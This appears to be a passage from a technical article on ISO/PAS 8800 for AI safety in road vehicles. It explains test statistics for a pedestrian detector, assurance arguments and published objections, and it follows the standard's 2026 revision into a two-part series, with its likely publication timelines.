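How much testing the team needs depends on how confident it wants to be. If encounters are independent and the true miss rate is one in 1,000, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* encounters is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 encounters. The team would therefore need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is within the limit. With one miss, it would need about 4,700. A test set of 2,200 frames, the minimum in one example requirement in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*,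 would be too small if each frame showed one pedestrian.

Even a perfect result in 3,000 encounters would reveal little about the man with the umbrella. If low sun and a large umbrella coincide once in 10,000 encounters, there is about a 74% chance that the test includes no such case. The team would have to create rare combinations deliberately, for example by staging them on a test track or simulating them. Clause 12 covers both physical and virtual testing.

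Clause 13 covers safety analysis, which addresses the causes of errors. UL Solutions gives the example of an animal missing from the training data because nobody had specified it. When such an animal appears on the road, its presence is the triggering condition, and the detector may miss it. Similarly, the team might trace the umbrella error to a gap in its data specification, add a requirement for umbrellas and retrain the detector. The techniques include fault trees, which work backwards from a dangerous event to its possible causes. Annex E gives an example of another method, STPA, which is used to identify unsafe control actions in the system as a whole.

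### Operation, tools and the assurance argument

The requirement still applies after the car is sold. Clause 14 covers field data and how to evaluate new risks and change a model in use. If a new style of electric scooter made some riders hard to recognise, the carmaker might restrict the function until it had a better model. According to Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, a modified AI system needs new approval before it goes back into operation. The team would also have to repeat relevant tests on people without scooters.

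For clause 15, the team would examine the training framework, the labelling program and the program that calculates the miss rate.

All this evidence goes into the assurance argument under clause 8. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes building the argument as an activity that spans the entire system life cycle, so the team should start early and keep the argument up to date. The top claim might be that the detector meets its safety requirements in the specified conditions, supported by claims about the data, tests, architecture and monitoring, each with evidence. Clause 8 also covers the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. The team can calculate a numerical result from the 3,000 encounters, but it still has to argue that they resemble those on the roads where customers will drive.

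Annex B gives a pattern for such an argument and a way to record why a reader should trust its weaker points. The team can attach a justification to an assumption, a piece of evidence or the step from evidence to claim. For the detector, the team might justify the assumption that encounters in the test set are independent, because the calculation of 2,995 depends on it.

Annex C addresses the gaps in ISO 26262 that the 2021 proposal set out to fill. In about seven pages, it adapts part 4, on development at the system level, and part 6, on software, for machine learning. Annex F covers the related problem of identifying software units in a system based on neural networks. Engineers can test each unit of a conventional program against its own specification. But in the pedestrian detector, a single layer of the network has no requirement of its own, such as "find the legs", so the team first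 has to decide what counts as a unit.

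## The revision into a series of International Standards

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, almost 14 months after publishing it. ISO apparently planned at first to replace it with two more PAS documents. The catalogue record for the published text (ISO, 2024) lists the preliminary work items PAS 8800-1 and PAS 8800-2 as its revisions, both with the status "abandon". Proposals for two full International Standards took their place.

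| Date in 2026 | Project | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Marked for revision (90.92) |
| 3 March | ISO 8800-1 and ISO 8800-2 | Arrival of proposals for International Standards (00.00) |
| 16 March | PAS 8800-2 | End of the preliminary item (00.98) |
| 2 June | TR 25016 and TR 25026 | Start of two Technical Reports |
| 7 October | ISO 8800-1 and ISO 8800-2 | Registration as approved projects (20.00) |

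The two plans overlapped by 13 days. ISO (2026) dates the proposal for the new part 2 to 3 March, and the old PAS item for part 2 stayed open until 16 March. The end date of the PAS item for part 1 is not public. The committee probably dropped the idea of another PAS once it decided to aim for full standards, but no public document explains the change. The record for the abandoned part 2 repeats the 2024 scope word for word, so it does not show how the committee would have divided the content.

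National members must have voted on the new proposals between March and October, but the results are not public. Each new part must still pass another vote. If all 38 of SC 32's participating members voted and nobody else did, a part would need 29 votes in favour, compared with 20 for another PAS.

As of early December 2026, no public record showed that either part had moved to a later stage or that a part 3 existed. The records for the new parts do not list the PAS as their predecessor, but it almost certainly is, given the shared number, subject and committee. Schneider, the BMW engineer in WG 14, told Hengl that the next major step towards safe autonomous vehicles was to adopt ISO/PAS 8800 more widely and develop it further.

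### What the two parts will contain

The series has a new title, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the vocabulary and the technical and operational concepts for all the parts (ISO, 2026). Part 2 will contain the AI safety life cycle and the general requirements, which are to be "AI technology and application agnostic" (ISO, 2026). They should therefore apply equally to a decision tree that manages a battery and a neural network that detects pedestrians. Later parts can refine them for particular methods, such as machine learning, and for application examples. The design also allows for AI methods that do not exist yet.

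For the pedestrian detector, part 2 might require evidence that an AI component stays within its error limit under specified conditions. A machine-learning part could then add that test images must not come from the same video sequences as the training images. That rule would not apply to an AI method that does not learn from data. The split would let WG 14 update the machine-learning rules without reopening the general ones, which is useful in a field that changes quickly. But engineers would have to work with several documents, and part 2 alone might be too general to be of much use for a neural network.

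Some of the 2024 text would fit part 2 with little change. Abbaspour and colleagues list the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for deriving AI safety requirements: functional requirements, safety requirements allocated to the AI system, definitions of the input space, AI safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. None of these depends on machine learning. Much of the long clause on data is specific to machine learning, so it probably belongs in a later part.

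Part 1 has to deal with differences in how standards define artificial intelligence. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the safety of automated driving systems, compares these definitions. ISO/IEC TR 24028 and ISO 29119 refer to an engineered system's capability to acquire, process and apply knowledge and skills. ISO/PAS 8800 applies the term "AI system" to any vehicle system or component that uses at least one AI model, so a battery estimator with a small neural network qualifies, however modest its abilities. According to the paper, such differences can make the standards and regulations hard to navigate. A common vocabulary in part 1 would help within the 8800 series, but it would not change the definitions in other standards.

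The new texts also change the scope, replacing the three sources of risk named in 2024 (output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors) with "AI errors". The March proposals already used this term, and no public document explains the change. Part 1 will presumably define it. Until then, it is unclear whether an AI error includes a failed memory cell that corrupts the detector's output, which the 2024 wording plainly covered.

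The new scopes cover the same vehicles as before, but they no longer mention AI outside the vehicle, software tools that use AI, or a primary focus on machine learning. The scopes are short summaries of documents that WG 14 has yet to write, so the omissions do not show that the final texts will treat those subjects differently.

### What early users found lacking

The most detailed objection comes from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, in which Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors describe the methods behind the company's Personal Pilot L3. This level 3 system lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper explains one company's approach with simplified numbers and does not compare cars developed with and without ISO/PAS 8800. It builds on ISO/PAS 8800 and shares its emphasis on data and tools over program code.

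Before applying ISO/PAS 8800, engineers must turn the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves this step to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues argue that this does not work at level 3, because ISO 21448 calls for this breakdown of risk but is vague about how to do it.

At level 2, a lane-keeping system can have a simple limit on its steering force, so that the driver can correct most of the remaining errors. The paper gives one failure in 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate, which a carmaker can demonstrate on the road. At level 3, the driver is a much weaker safeguard, so the sensors and software need far lower failure rates. Demonstrating them by testing the complete car would take a large fleet and many years.

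The pedestrian detector shows why the breakdown matters. Suppose the carmaker accepts one missed pedestrian in 10,000 hours of driving, and the car meets ten pedestrians an hour. A detector that misses one in 1,000 pedestrians would miss one every 100 hours on average. To meet the vehicle's target, the carmaker could add a radar that detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians the detector misses, or demand a detector that is 100 times better.

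Werling and his co-authors start from the parts of the system and calculate upwards. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. A sensor with no misses could still have a failure rate above zero, so the authors estimate the three probabilities as *p*₁ = 1/1,002, *p*₂ = 2/1,002 and *p*₃ = 3/1,002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss the same person:

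*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

This is about one failure in 91,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, the carmaker would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, or 100 times as much data.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, an assumption made for a first analysis. If heavy rain blinded the camera and the lidar together in one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail about ten times as often as the formula predicts. A standard for how carmakers break down risk would therefore also have to cover how they check for shared causes of failure.

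The public scopes of the new parts do not address this objection. Part 2 will cover AI errors that make the vehicle behave unsafely, but its scope mentions neither an acceptable level of risk nor a way to divide it among components. A later part on automated driving could cover both. The remedy may also belong in ISO 21448, where Werling and his co-authors locate much of the problem. WG 14 has probably heard the objection, because the paper lists a Moritz Schneider among those thanked for reviewing it, and he is presumably the BMW engineer who takes part in the group.

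*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares the guidance in several standards and the EU's AI Act on the weaknesses of deep neural networks in automated driving. It rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive on risks specific to machine learning. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 addresses poor robustness, poor generalisation to new situations and a lack of explainability, and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples).

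The paper still concludes that the standards together do not fully cover the networks' varied limitations. It notes that the American standard ANSI/UL 4600 explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerability, meaning that small, deliberate changes to an input can cause a network to make errors. The paper compares the standards' texts and does not test how well the recommended measures work. Some gaps were to be expected because WG 14 chose not to cover deep neural networks in detail. The new structure could fill them, but only once it includes a part on machine learning.

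*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* compares the measures that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for value alignment with the problems of using a language model in a car. It presents a safety argument as a diagram, which starts from a claim about the vehicle's architecture and covers alignment and latency, the delay before the model responds. The paper finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete, and it describes one possible measure as untested in safety-critical settings. Its own argument is an initial one and it includes no trial in a vehicle, so it identifies missing guidance but does not show that its approach would be enough.

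Part of the problem is the division of work between companies. A carmaker that buys a language model may know little about its training, which the paper calls the upstream side, but can restrict what the model does downstream in the car, for example by blocking commands to the brakes. The paper raises the question of what safety engineers and model providers owe each other. The new scopes allow for further AI methods but do not mention language models or the duties of their providers.

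Skoglund and colleagues considered ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for their battery estimator because the system has no complex sensors. They first decided which parts of the system could stay under ISO 26262 unchanged. The published objections mostly concern automated driving and language models, where requirements are harder to write and failures are harder to detect.

### The companion reports and the Chinese–US project

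WG 14 began two Technical Reports on 2 June 2026. The first, TR 25016, appears in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). The scope field is empty in BSI's *PD ISO/TR 25016 Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, so the title is the only public guide to the report's content. The title refers to the 2024 document, not the new series. If the report follows the clauses of the PAS, it may need an update soon after part 2 is published.

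BSI published a worked example of this kind, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components*, in January 2025, a month after ISO published the PAS. It applies the framework to object detection with machine learning, and covers the verification of the AI component and the documents a team has to produce. TR 25016 could extend the approach to other uses, but no public document connects it to BSI's example.

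The second report, TR 25026, is titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (DIN, 2026). Its scope is not public either. Guidance on metrics would be useful because the same test can give very different results depending on what a team counts. If a pedestrian is in view for 30 video frames and the detector misses the pedestrian in three of them, the miss rate is 10% when counted by frame and zero when counted by pedestrian. Neither report can oblige a carmaker to use a particular measure, since Technical Reports only provide information.

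In September 2026, Chinese media announced what may be another project. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a German-language report from the broadcaster CRI, describes an international standard on AI safety in cars, with Chinese and US experts as joint project leaders and specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries taking part. According to the report, this is the first time China has led an international standard in this field, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approved the start of the project. The report gives no ISO number or committee.

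According to the report, existing international standards offer general principles but no detailed rules for automated driving. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the new document should set quantitative indicators and control risks from safety analysis to monitoring on the road. The plans also include requirements for system architecture, model design, hardware and datasets, and several levels of fault diagnosis and redundancy.

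TR 25026 is the closest match to the Chinese–US project among WG 14's registered projects. Both concern measurement, and ISO registered the report three months before the announcement. But CRI describes concrete requirements, which a Technical Report may not contain, and a focus on automated driving, which the title of TR 25026 does not mention. Loose use of "standard" in the press could explain the first mismatch but not the second. ISO 8800-2 fits less well because its requirements are to be independent of the application. A later part of the 8800 series would fit better, but none is on record. The evidence is inconclusive, so it is safer to treat the Chinese–US project as separate until ISO or SAC gives its number.

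This project comes closest to answering the objection from BMW. Li gave a failure rate of at most one incident in 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, and said that engineers must divide this rate among AI subsystems in different scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that they have already done so.

The figure is hard to judge because the report does not define "incident", which could mean a collision, a missed pedestrian or a moment when the system switches itself off. Demonstrating the target would also take a lot of testing. If failures occur at a constant rate, a carmaker needs about 30,000 failure-free hours to claim the target with 95% confidence. If the allowance were split equally among four subsystems, and a failure in any of them counted, each would have to fail no more than once in 40,000 hours. Demonstrating that directly would take about 120,000 failure-free hours per subsystem.

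### When the PAS expires and the new parts are due

The PAS reaches its first three-year limit on 13 December 2027, 14 months after ISO registered the two new parts. ISO has offered committees development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months from registration to publication. The track for the 8800 series is not public, so the table gives the publication date under each, and the date if the new parts took 1,190 days, as the PAS did.

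| Time from registration | Publication of both parts | After the PAS's first limit | Before its final limit, 13 December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 7 April 2028 | 4 months | 32 months |
| 24 months | 7 October 2028 | 10 months | 26 months |
| 36 months | 7 October 2029 | 22 months | 14 months |
| Same time as the PAS | 9 January 2030 | 25 months | 11 months |

Even on the fastest track, the new parts would arrive almost four months too late. To avoid a gap, ISO will need to extend the PAS unless WG 14 works much faster than last time. One extension would cover all the dates in the table, but no public record showed one by early December 2026.

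With a one-year extension, the rules allow the new parts to reach the approval stage as late as 7 October 2030. The PAS took 114 days from the opening of its vote to publication. At that pace, the new standards would come out in late January 2031, about seven weeks after the PAS expires for good.

The machine-learning guidance has a tighter schedule because ISO has not yet registered a part for it. If part 2 is as independent of technology as its scope suggests, withdrawing the PAS when parts 1 and 2 come out would leave carmakers without much of the current text on data and training. SC 32 could keep the PAS in force alongside them until a machine-learning part is ready. On a 36-month track, ISO would have to register that part by 13 December 2027 to publish it before the PAS reaches its final limit. If the part took as long to develop as the PAS did, the deadline would be 10 September 2027.
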